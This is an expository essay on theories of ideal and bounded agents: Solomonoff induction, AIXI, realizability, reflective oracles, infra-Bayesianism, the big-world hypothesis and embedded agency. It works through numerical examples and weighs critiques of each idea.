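Suppose the owner writes 1 for each wet morning and 0 for each dry one. Now imagine a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. The chance that the coin spells out one particular program of 10 bits is 2^−10, or one in 1,024. For a program of 20 bits it is about one in a million. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string of observations x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. In the notation of *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), it is roughly

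M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The probability that tomorrow is wet is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the record so far with a 1 added. Programs that contradict the record are excluded, and the shorter ones among the rest have more weight.

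If some program generates the record exactly, and the shortest such program is K bits long, the predictor's total error stays within a bound that does not grow with time.

1. That program contributes 2^−K to M(x) however long the record gets, so M(x) never falls below 2^−K.
2. The probabilities m that the predictor gave to each morning's bit, multiplied together, come to at least M(x). The sum of −ln m over all mornings is therefore at most K ln 2.
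3. The error on each bit is 1 − m, which is never more than −ln m.

So, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) puts the bound,

total error ≤ K · ln 2 ≈ 0.69 · K

If the shortest program has 100 bits, the predictor's errors add up to at most 69.3 over all time. Its error is at least 1/2 whenever it gives the wrong bit the higher probability, so this can happen at most 138 times. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a similar bound holds when the world is partly random. In that case, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones has a bound that depends only on the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities.

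The bound helps less when the true program is long. If the owner's harbour needs a program of 20,000 bits, the bound allows a total error of nearly 13,900, but being completely wrong every morning for twenty years would produce a total of only about 7,300. The program's length also depends on the choice of universal machine. If translating between two machines takes a 1,000-bit program, switching from one to the other can add 693 to the bound.

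The greater drawback is that no program can compute M. One can run all programs for longer and longer and add up the weights of those that have printed x, but a program that has not yet printed x may still print it, and no general method can rule this out. A different prior would not avoid this problem, because for any computable predictor, someone can write a program that runs it and outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. In the computable world this program generates, the predictor's error is at least 1/2 on every bit.

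### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, also acts. At step t, after a history h, it chooses the act a_t that maximises

Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [ r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γ^{m−t}·r_m ] · ξ(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m)

where

ξ(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) · ν(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m)

- Each e is a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1.
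- Each ν is an environment, a program that takes the agent's acts and gives probabilities for its percepts. The sum runs over all of them.
- w_ν(h) is the weight of environment ν. It starts at 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and Bayes' rule revises it as the history grows.
- The square bracket holds the discounted reward up to step m, when the agent's life ends.
- The alternating sums and maxima are backward induction over the agent's remaining percepts and acts.

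*Quantum AIXI* (2025) uses the same components but puts the sum over environments first. Taken literally, this order would let the agent plan its later actions as if it already knew which environment it was in.

A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose only two programs fit the owner's experience. Sailing earns 1 every year in the first and 0 in the second, while staying in harbour earns 0.5 a year in both. The first program is two bits longer, so it has a quarter of the second's weight, or 0.2 against 0.8. If she has only one year, she should stay, because sailing has an expected value of 0.2 and staying earns 0.5. If she has ten years and does not discount, she can sail in the first year, then keep sailing if it earned 1 and stay in harbour if it earned 0. That plan is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (9 × 0.5) = 5.6, against 5 for staying throughout. AIXI therefore explores when the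 expected gain from information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it, without a separate rule for exploring.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the problem of artificial intelligence, though more a theory than an algorithm because it is only limit-computable. A problem is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, but that a version which accepts actions within some small ε of the best is. Finding the exact best action is harder because the agent must distinguish a tie from a very small difference.

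Covering every computable world also doesn't guarantee that AIXI acts well in all of them. Suppose its prior gives a probability of 0.9 to a world where leaving the harbour brings a reward of 0 forever, and staying earns 0.2 a step. If the maximum reward is 1 a step, leaving is worth at most 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 a step, so the agent stays and never finds out whether it was right. Leike and Hutter call such priors dogmatic. They are easy to construct, since one can choose a universal machine on which the program for that world is very short. The agent's predictions are still accurate, because it correctly expects 0.2 a step for staying.

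### When the truth is not on the list

Realizability is the assumption that the agent gives positive probability to the true environment. Solomonoff's prior satisfies this assumption for every computable world, but an agent that can consider only a short list of hypotheses often cannot rely on it.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 1/4 or with probability 3/4. She thinks them equally likely. A head is three times as probable under 3/4 as under 1/4, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After H heads and T tails,

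odds of 3/4 against 1/4 = 3^(H − T)

The lead of heads over tails does not drift toward either side, but its size after n tosses is typically about √n. A lead of six makes her 99.86% sure of 3/4. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 96% chance that she is at least this sure of one of her two hypotheses, both of which are false. The lead also returns to zero infinitely often, so she never settles on one hypothesis. She repeatedly loses her near certainty and regains it, sometimes about the other hypothesis. Learning has made her predictions worse, because before the first toss she gave heads the correct probability of 1/2.

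Bayes' rule still limits her total surprise. *Embedded World-Models*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests thinking of hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts to varying degrees. Because she gave each expert a prior of 1/2, her probability for the whole sequence of tosses is at least half of what either expert gives it. Her total surprise is therefore at most one bit more than the better expert's. But both experts predict poorly, averaging about 1.21 bits of surprise per toss, while someone who knew that the coin was fair would average 1.

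Robert Berk proved in 1966 where beliefs concentrate when the true hypothesis is missing. Under fairly general conditions, the agent's probability gathers on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The distance of a hypothesis Q from the truth P is the extra surprise per observation from using Q:

D = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) ), over all possible observations x

For the fair coin, both hypotheses are at a distance of 0.21, so Berk's result does not favor either one. If the coin really lands heads 55% of the time, 3/4 is at a distance of 0.14 and 1/4 is at 0.29, so the agent will become certain of 3/4. She will then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and will lose an average of five cents per toss for as long as she plays.

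This suggests that the closest available hypothesis can still be bad to act on. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that without realizability, an agent's estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be badly wrong, and it may fail to identify what causes what. They add that in a world no program can reproduce, AIXI would still predict nearly as well as any computable predictor, but the known results about the quality of its actions all assume realizability.

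### Why AIXI is missing from its own list

A world that contains a second AIXI is uncomputable, even without exotic physics. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, an environment could run it and give the agent no reward while it did what AIXI would do, but a reward of 1 at every step once it had done anything else. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some starting weight 2^−K, and the weight would never fall below that because the environment's predictions would always be correct. AIXI would therefore always expect deviating to bring a reward of at least 2^−K per step, while it learned that carrying on would bring almost none. It would eventually deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

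In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The matcher wins 1 if the coins show the same side, and her opponent wins 1 if they differ. If AIXI plays someone who always repeats heads, heads, tails, Solomonoff's bound limits how often it can mispredict the next coin. If it plays another AIXI, no program on its list reproduces the opponent's play, so the bound does not apply. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives a game against another AIXI as an example of something AIXI cannot accurately model. Adding the opponent's strategy to the list would not be enough to solve this. If neither player randomised and each learned to predict the other perfectly, the matcher would always match and her opponent would always avoid a match, which is impossible.

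Game theorists say that a player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game will end up close to an equilibrium if they meet this condition, know their own payoffs and choose optimally given their beliefs. It is hard to find a class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

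Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these her opponent is using, her best response is also in the class. If the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, her best response may lie outside it.

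### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues built a far larger class using a device from Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*. An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers questions which programs cannot answer for themselves. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether a machine T, given input x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The machine T may itself consult the same oracle. If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes, and if it is below p, the oracle answers no. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (It has some further freedom when T might run forever.)

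The oracle's freedom to randomise prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be false, because always answering yes would make the probability 0 and always answering no would make it 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the probability is exactly 1/2 and either answer is allowed.

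A player can use the oracle to choose her best act. She builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If heads is worth 0.7 to her and tails 0.5, the probability is 0.6, the answer is yes, and she shows heads. If they are worth the same, the oracle may choose for her at random. Her whole strategy is then a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class of strategies that such programs can carry out. That class contains every computable strategy and also the optimal strategies for priors over the class itself, so the players have a grain of truth.

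Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not fully prove what this implies for Kalai and Lehrer's players, and they supply a proof. If two such players know they are playing matching pennies and care mostly about the present round, they end up showing heads and tails about equally often.

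If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues describe a matcher who repeats heads, heads, tails forever against an opponent who always shows heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three. Either player could easily do better, but both have dogmatic priors under which any change looks disastrous. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Agents that do this keep exploring, and in any computable game the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1.

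A program can approximate a reflective oracle, because a limit-computable one exists, but it cannot compute how close the approximation is. The agents also need unlimited computing power and must share a single oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this sharing hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had raised another difficulty in 2001. If each payoff includes a tiny random amount, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players have no reason to randomise and cannot both learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class excludes arbitrary real-valued payoffs, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make two acts tie exactly. This answers the theorem, but convergence in matching pennies then depends on exact ties produced by a hypothetical oracle.

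### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, lets an agent describe part of its environment and leave the rest open. A Bayesian hypothesis is a probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such distributions, and the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The agent has a prior over these sets and judges each policy by the worst case within each set:

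value of a policy = Σ w_H · [ the lowest expected reward of the policy over all distributions in H ]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses H and w_H is the prior weight of H.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest could be anything. Suppose an agent scores 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and 0.6 for passing. An infra-Bayesian agent that has learned this pattern guesses 0 on the predictable bits. It passes on the others, because any guess, even a random one, has an expected score of at most 1/2 in the worst case. It therefore averages 0.8 per bit whatever the unpredictable bits turn out to be.

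By comparison, a Bayesian might also know that every second bit is 0 but think each of the others is 1 with a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. If the other bits are really fair coin tosses, she will nearly always feel sure enough to guess, and will average about 0.75. If something predicts her guesses and sets those bits to the opposite, she will average about 0.65.

She can reply that a fair coin should have been on her list, and adding it would fix this example. Kosoy answers that any distribution the agent can compute, including an average over many others, still makes definite predictions about the open bits, and the real process may be too complex for any of them. An infra-Bayesian can decline to predict those bits.

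Updating is more difficult, as Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones shows. An agent wins if the ball drawn is yellow, and otherwise she may bet on black or red. If she plans to bet on black, her probability of winning is exactly 2/3. If she plans to bet on red, it could be as low as 1/3, so she plans to bet on black. Then she learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, her worst-case probability of winning is 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so she abandons her plan. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by replacing the sets of distributions with more general objects that also record what the agent would have won in the cases she has ruled out. Because the calculation still includes her possible winnings on yellow, she still bets on black.

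The theory's guarantees are bounds on regret, which here means how far an agent's reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed had it known the right hypothesis from the start. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved such bounds for online decision problems in which an adversary may pick any distribution from the true set at each step. Their upper and lower bounds do not match, and they did not address how much computation the agent needs. The theory still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which one of the agent's sets must contain the true environment. The agent can always meet this condition by adding a set that contains every environment, but the worst case in that set is so bad that learning it is true would not help the agent choose what to do.

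### Is an uncomputable ideal a useful standard?

Richard Ngo argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that ideal Bayesian reasoning is a poor standard for reasoners with limited resources. He compares it with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a huge table. If the table held the best act for every possible input over the next million years, Blockhead would behave like a perfect agent, but studying it would teach us little about thinking because it doesn't think. Ngo thinks Solomonoff's predictor has the same defect. It simulates every possible universe, which is a different kind of activity from reasoning and gives the same results only in the limit.

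He also argues that the ideal is a bad guide for people. An ideal Bayesian never needs to reconsider old evidence, takes every far-fetched hypothesis into account, and gains nothing by predicting before seeing the data. A person who imitated any of these habits would reason worse. Defenders say she should ignore such features because they depend on infinite computing power, but then she is using some other standard to decide which features to copy.

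Several people defended idealisation in the comments on Ngo's post. One compared Solomonoff's predictor to the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine that nobody can build but that a good engine designer should know about. Another pointed out that complexity theory and thermodynamics also study infinite limits, and that we learn a great deal from them about finite algorithms and finite amounts of gas. Ngo conceded that complexity theory's success was an interesting case and had not been obvious in advance. Someone else noted that the matrix multiplication algorithms with the best theoretical running times are impractical. The usefulness of an idealisation therefore has to be shown separately in each field.

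Demski and Garrabrant partly agree with the theorists. They don't mind that nobody can run AIXI, since they study it to understand something that also matters for agents people can run. But they think AIXI's size hides the problems they care about, which are those an agent faces when it is part of its world. These problems differ in kind from approximating a Bayesian update.

Many different programs would play perfect chess if they had unlimited time, but most of them play badly when given only a minute. So the fact that a program approaches the ideal in the limit doesn't explain why it works with the time it has. Depth-limited search cuts short an impossible calculation and still plays well, but this supports the defenders less than it seems to.

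*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a predictor close to Solomonoff's ideal may still predict badly in some computable worlds. The proof alters the ideal predictions only after histories to which they assign extremely low probability. Suppose such a history has a probability of one in 10^12, and the altered predictor makes a million bad predictions after it. This adds at most one millionth to its average divergence from the ideal. But that history is certain to occur in some world, where the total squared error is 500,000. In general, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest program for the world.

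A defender can answer that this measures closeness in the wrong way. A predictor that gave every string at least a thousandth of Solomonoff's probability would keep his bound, with only ln 1000 (about 6.9) added to the total error. We know to want this kind of closeness because of the ideal theory. But no computable predictor can have it, because each one fails in the world that always outputs whatever the predictor considers less likely. An agent with limited resources therefore has to predict badly in some computable worlds, and an ideal that predicts well in all of them is little help in choosing which.

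## Agents much smaller than their environment

In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton consider agents that are orders of magnitude smaller than their world, which they think is the case in many decision problems. Such an agent cannot perceive the whole state of the world or represent the best act for every state. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), which summarises an earlier talk by Javed, even infinite data would not remove this limit. An investor with enough data could eventually trust her optimised portfolio, but an agent in a big world would still lack the capacity to store the full solution.

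### Will faster computers close the gap?

Javed and Sutton argue, with good reason, that many problems will stay big as computing power grows. Better hardware also produces more data to process. If the boat's owner replaces her daily note of "wet" or "dry" with a video camera, she goes from recording one bit a day to hundreds of millions of bits a second. Much of an agent's environment also consists of other agents, who can buy the same computers. A trader who doubles the size of her forecasting model gains little if every other trader does the same, because the market also becomes more complicated.

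*The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws two practical conclusions. Agents should keep learning for as long as they act, instead of learning a fixed solution first and then acting on it. Researchers should also compare algorithms under a limit on computation, because the algorithm that performs best when an agent is large enough to master the test may not be the best for a smaller agent. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) had already aimed at long-lived agents in a "vastly more complex world".

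The opposing view is that many real problems have simple solutions, which an agent with spare capacity can find and store. The hypothesis compares the agent with the world, but an agent only needs enough capacity for a good policy. In the counter game, a single rule about multiples of three is enough. Dong and colleagues also proved a bound that supports this view and holds regardless of how many states the environment has.

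Go is probably the best evidence for this view. The game has far more positions than any program could store, yet a network of some tens of millions of numbers, fixed once training ends, can beat strong humans when combined with search. The evidence is not entirely favourable, because KataGo's fixed network lost to the same ring trick in game after game, since nothing that happened in one game changed how it played the next. The search also analyses every position afresh, so the program's success doesn't come from a stored solution alone.

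*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which the error of language models keeps falling as the models grow. In the formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, ten times as many parameters roughly halves the part of the error that depends on the model's size. If a small model could hold the whole solution, these gains should have stopped. The studies therefore support the claim that the world is bigger than the agent. They give much weaker support to the advice that an agent should keep learning, because developers trained these models towards a fixed solution and the models work well.

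*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adopts the hypothesis as a reason for agents to keep interacting with the world. In their call for papers for a workshop on reinforcement learning in big worlds, Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues (2026) invited work on agents that observe only a small part of the state. Both show interest in the hypothesis but add no evidence for it.

### Tracking in a world that never changes

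Suppose the boat's bilge is wet on 80% of winter mornings and 20% of summer ones, year after year. An owner who takes account of the season needs two fixed numbers, one for each season. If her model can hold only one number and can't include the season, the best value for that number will rise every autumn and fall every spring, so the world will seem to her to keep changing even though it follows a fixed rule. She can converge, settling on the long-run average of 50%, or she can track, moving her number towards recent observations. If she tracks, her number will be near 80% by midwinter.

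Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, use an example called the Black and White problem to show that tracking can beat any converging algorithm in a world like this. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, gives full details of what appears to be the same problem under the name "Half-Moon World". Twenty places form a ring, with ten black ones side by side and ten white ones side by side. At each step the agent either wanders to a neighbouring place or looks at the colour of the place where it stands. It has to predict the probability y that a look will show black, and it can store a single number w:

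y = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))
w ← w + α · (s − y), after each look

Here s is 1 if the agent saw black and 0 if it saw white, and the step size α sets how far each look moves w. The agent's loss is the negative natural log of the probability it gave to the colour it then saw.

A converging agent shrinks α until w settles. Half of the places are black, so w settles at 0 and the agent always predicts 1/2, with a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) on every look. No other fixed w gives a lower average loss.

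A tracking agent keeps α large. With α = 2 and w starting at 0, seeing black once raises w to 1 and the prediction to 0.73. Seeing black again raises the prediction to 0.82. If the agent then sees white, the prediction drops to 0.47. The last few colours are a good guide to the next one because the agent usually takes a while to wander out of a region.

Koop ran each setting 30 times for 200,000 steps and measured the loss over the second half. The table gives her results for the best step size. The last column gives the calculated loss of a different agent, which never changes its rule but remembers the last colour it saw.

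| Share of steps spent looking | Best α | Loss when tracking | Loss when converged | Loss of a fixed rule that remembers one colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

Tracking helps most when the agent looks often, because the colour then rarely changes between looks. Very large step sizes did worse than converging, because a single observation can change the prediction too much. With α = 64, seeing black once moves w from 0 to 32, and if the next look shows white, the loss is 32, as much as a converged agent accumulates in 46 looks. When looks were rare, it helped to shrink w a little at every step, so that the prediction drifted back towards 1/2 between looks.

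The fixed rule in the last column assigns a probability of 98%, 94% or 87% to the colour being the same as last time, depending on how often the agent looks. It does at least as well as tracking in all three cases. So tracking beats fixed solutions that have no memory of the latest look, and it does so by using w as that memory. With one more bit of memory, the agent can converge without doing worse than tracking. With enough memory to keep a probability for each of the twenty places, it could do better still.

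A defender of tracking can answer that the extra bit is useful only to a designer who knows that the colours come in runs. The tracking agent exploited the runs without being told about them, and a big world may contain far more such regularities than an agent could reserve memory for. That seems right, but whether a problem is like this has to be settled case by case.

Koop's thesis also reports a larger test, on a 5 × 5 Go board. The program judged positions by adding up learned weights for small patterns of stones. One version learned a single set of weights for the whole game. Another started each game with nothing learned and learned during play, from simulated games that began at the current position. The second version won most of the games, even though it had less learning time in total. A pattern that is usually good may be bad in the current position, and a program with too few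 weights to represent such exceptions can still adjust its weights to suit that position. A third version, which combined lasting weights with temporary ones, beat both.

The agent also has to find a good step size, α. Sutton and colleagues let an algorithm learn α from experience and found that this had a large long-term effect in the Black and White problem, but only a small one in a comparable problem where converging was best. A tracking agent always depends on its step size, even after a converging agent would have stopped needing it.

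### Limiting what an agent can retain

To turn the hypothesis into mathematics, someone has to say what makes an agent small. Kumar and colleagues measure it by information. Their agent compresses its whole history H into a state U, which it updates from the previous state and the newest observation. The mutual information I(H; U) is the amount by which knowing U reduces uncertainty about H, and the agent's capacity c is a cap on it:

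I(H; U) ≤ c, at every step

An agent whose only memory is ten yes-or-no cells, for example, retains at most ten bits about its past. Its error is the average distance, measured as in Berk's theorem, between the probabilities the full history would justify and those the agent gives.

They then propose two criteria for a "big world simulator", an artificial environment where researchers could test small agents and expect the results to hold in the real world.

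One criterion is that more capacity should always help substantially. The lowest error an agent of capacity c can reach should be proportional, up to constant factors, to 1/c^k for some positive k. If k is 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth, however large the agent already is. In many standard statistical problems, the error instead falls exponentially. If it is 2^(−c), an agent with 20 bits already has an error of about one millionth, so more capacity can barely help. Kumar and colleagues call this criterion "no diminishing returns", which is slightly misleading because only the proportional benefit of multiplying the capacity stays constant. With an error of 1/c, going from 10 bits to 20 reduces the error by 0.05, but going from 20 to 30 reduces it by only 0.017.

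The other criterion is that the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. Kumar and colleagues also want an agent with unlimited memory to eventually stop being surprised by the environment, so that limited capacity is the only reason to keep learning. Common tests don't meet this second requirement. In Permuted MNIST, a program has to recognise images of handwritten digits whose pixels have been shuffled, and the shuffle changes from time to time. An agent of any size has to learn each new shuffle. They also object that agents can become too large for such tests by using methods that would need far too many computing resources in most real applications.

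Kumar and colleagues recognise that an agent's small size is not enough to make continual learning worthwhile. Suppose an agent faces one of 1,000 unrelated questions each day, drawn at random, learns the answer afterwards, and can store ten answers. Even with its memory full, it will not know the answer on 99% of days. Swapping an old answer for a new one never improves its chances, so it may as well stop learning after the first ten. But if each day's question has a 90% chance of repeating the previous day's, an agent that always stores the latest answer will be right over 90% of the time. The case for tracking therefore needs a second assumption, that recent experience is a better guide to the near future than old experience. Kumar and colleagues think environments without this property are unrealistic, and they are surely right about weather, conversations and board games.

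They prove that a limited agent's error is the sum of two parts, forgetting and implasticity. Forgetting is the loss of information that would have been useful later, as when the agent discards an answer just before the same question comes up again. Implasticity is the failure to take in useful information from a new observation, as when the agent doesn't store today's answer and gets the same question tomorrow. On this account, losing information adds no error if it would never have been useful again, but many existing tests penalise an agent for forgetting anything.

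Their example of a simulator is Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours read 000, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 1. On an infinite row, this rule can carry out any computation. The agent sees only a stretch of the row and has to predict what it will see next. In their experiment, a neural network's error fell as layers were added, roughly as the first criterion requires. But they simulated a finite row with its ends joined, so a large enough agent could in principle represent the whole row. They also measured capacity by the number of layers, which is not the quantity in their definition.

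### An agent made of its environment

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that a cap on retained information is hard to measure or enforce, and that any cap imposed from outside stops researchers from studying what larger agents can do. They instead make the agent part of its environment, which limits the agent without an external cap because the environment is always larger than the agent.

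One kind of environment much larger than its agent is a grid on which a local rule can carry out any computation. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the grid is infinite, each cell is black or white, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a patch of cells that acts as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. Some of its cells receive inputs, some hold its internal state and some display its outputs. The grid's rule alone runs the automaton. The example is meant only to show that such environments exist.

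They prove that this agent is in the same position as the boat owner who cannot see her hull, except that there are infinitely many possible states.

1. Because the rule is local, the contents of a patch k steps from now depend only on the patch and a border around it, which widens as k grows.
2. Suppose that the agent's input cells are exactly this border. Then its next internal state depends only on its present internal state and its inputs.
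3. The grid as a whole follows a fixed rule, and the agent sees only its inputs. It therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process.
4. Every state of the grid has finitely many non-blank cells, so one could number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the list would never end.

Step 2 assumes that the environment can change the agent's internal state only through the agent's inputs, but real embedded agents lack this protection.

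In the Game of Life, the colour of a cell one step ahead depends on 9 cells. Ten steps ahead it depends on 21 × 21 = 441 cells, and a hundred steps ahead on 40,401. An agent of any fixed size can therefore look only a limited number of steps ahead before the relevant part of the grid is too big to store.

Lewandowski and colleagues next need a goal that rewards an agent for continual adaptation. They propose "interactivity". Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | y) for the length of the shortest one that prints x when given y. Over a chosen number of future steps,

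interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

where behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that always does the same thing scores about 0, because its future is simple to begin with. One that acts on coin tosses also scores about 0, because its past is no help in predicting its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but follows from what came before. They prove that the highest possible score rises with the agent's capacity and that an agent which stops learning falls short of it.

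This second result is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can have high interactivity without learning anything. Consider an agent that stores 1,000 random bits and plays them back in a loop. Printing the next 1,000 bits takes a program of about 1,000 bits from nothing but a very short one given the past, so the agent's interactivity is close to 1,000. The proof treats an automaton as having stopped learning only when its internal state freezes, so this agent counts as still learning because its loop counter keeps changing. For agents with adjustable parameters, the proof uses an approximate version of interactivity that is zero by definition once the agent's predictions stop changing, as Lewandowski and colleagues point out. They have shown that an agent that maximizes interactivity must keep learning, but not that an agent in a big world with some other goal must.

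The agent uses an approximate version of interactivity because no program can compute K in general. It simulates its next few steps and compares the squared errors of two copies of a predictor of its own future behaviour, one frozen and one that learns during the simulation. If the frozen copy's errors add up to 8 and the learning copy's to 3, interactivity is 5. The agent then adjusts its policy to increase this difference, so it looks for behaviour that it cannot yet predict but could quickly learn to predict.

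In the experiment, the agent observes only its own actions. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers, the agent looks 10 steps ahead, and its predictor is linear. The policy is a network of at most four layers. One version is linear, so each layer only multiplies and adds. The other is nonlinear, with units that output zero when their input is negative, as in many modern networks. The linear policy learned to produce slowly changing waves and sustained its interactivity. The nonlinear policy's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

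Lewandowski and colleagues suggest a partial explanation that has little to do with big worlds. Improving the policy requires tracing its effects back through 10 imagined steps of up to four layers each. This is like working back through a network up to 40 layers deep, and such calculations are often unstable when the layers are nonlinear. They also found it difficult to compare settings fairly, because the usual method of freezing an agent before testing it makes no sense here.

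Several linear layers in a row can compute only what one linear layer can. As long as no layer has fewer units than there are actions, a deeper linear network therefore has the same policies available as a shallower one, and depth only lets it change more quickly from one policy to another. This speed is a different kind of capacity from the retained information that Kumar and colleagues limit.

The test also has no outside world, so there is no hidden state to infer, no reward to earn and no other agent. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour that requires that level or less, including behaviour that earns reward. There is some reason to doubt this, because their most successful agent has a linear policy. However interactive it is, a linear policy cannot represent even the rule "run the pump if exactly one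 of the two alarms is sounding".

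## Agents that are part of the world they must model

Lewandowski and colleagues made their agent a patch of cells in a larger grid, mainly to keep it small. An agent inside its world may also need to predict its own decisions, a difficulty that has little to do with its size.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to compare an agent outside its world with one inside it. Alexei, the agent outside, plays a video game, which for him is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, and every other game he might be playing. He chooses by working out what each sequence of presses would lead to, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game. AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, works the same way.

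Emmy is part of the world she is trying to influence, and her choice of act is a fact about that world. She is smaller than the world and made of the same kind of material, so parts of her can break or change. She can alter her own workings, and other things in the world may resemble or predict her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded and agents like Alexei dualistic.

### Can an agent fit inside its own head?

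To model its environment in every detail, an agent that is part of that environment would have to model itself in every detail. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this self-model would be as big as the agent, so it could not fit inside the agent's head. Counting states makes the argument precise. If the agent's memory holds m bits and the rest of the world holds r bits, the memory can be in 2^m states and the whole world in 2^(m+r). With 10 bits of memory and 5 bits outside it, the world has 32,768 possible states and the memory has only 1,024, so each state of the memory must correspond to 32 states of the world on average.

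The count assumes that every combination of bits is possible. If the world were instead a row of a billion cells that always alternated between 0 and 1, one line could describe the whole row, and an agent of a few hundred cells could store that description. In the online version of Demski and Garrabrant's work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concedes that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions.

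But an agent can know the rules of its world and still be unable to predict what will happen. Suppose Emmy occupies 10,000 cells of a grid of a million, and each of her cells can simulate one cell per tick. She needs at least 100 ticks to simulate one tick of the whole grid, so she falls steadily further behind. She can predict only what she has a shortcut for, as astronomers have for eclipses. In a compressible world, therefore, she is limited by computing time, like a chess player who knows all the rules but can't work through every possible game.

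Self-reproducing programs raise a different objection. An English equivalent of such a program is the instruction: Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it writes out the entire instruction, even though it contains only a copy of half of itself and a rule for producing the rest. Programmers use the same trick, called quining, to write programs that have access to their own complete code. Emmy can therefore know her own program without containing an endless series of nested copies of herself, and Demski and Garrabrant rely on quining in their examples. However, her code stays fixed while the contents of her memory change as she thinks, and the counting argument is about those contents together with everything outside them.

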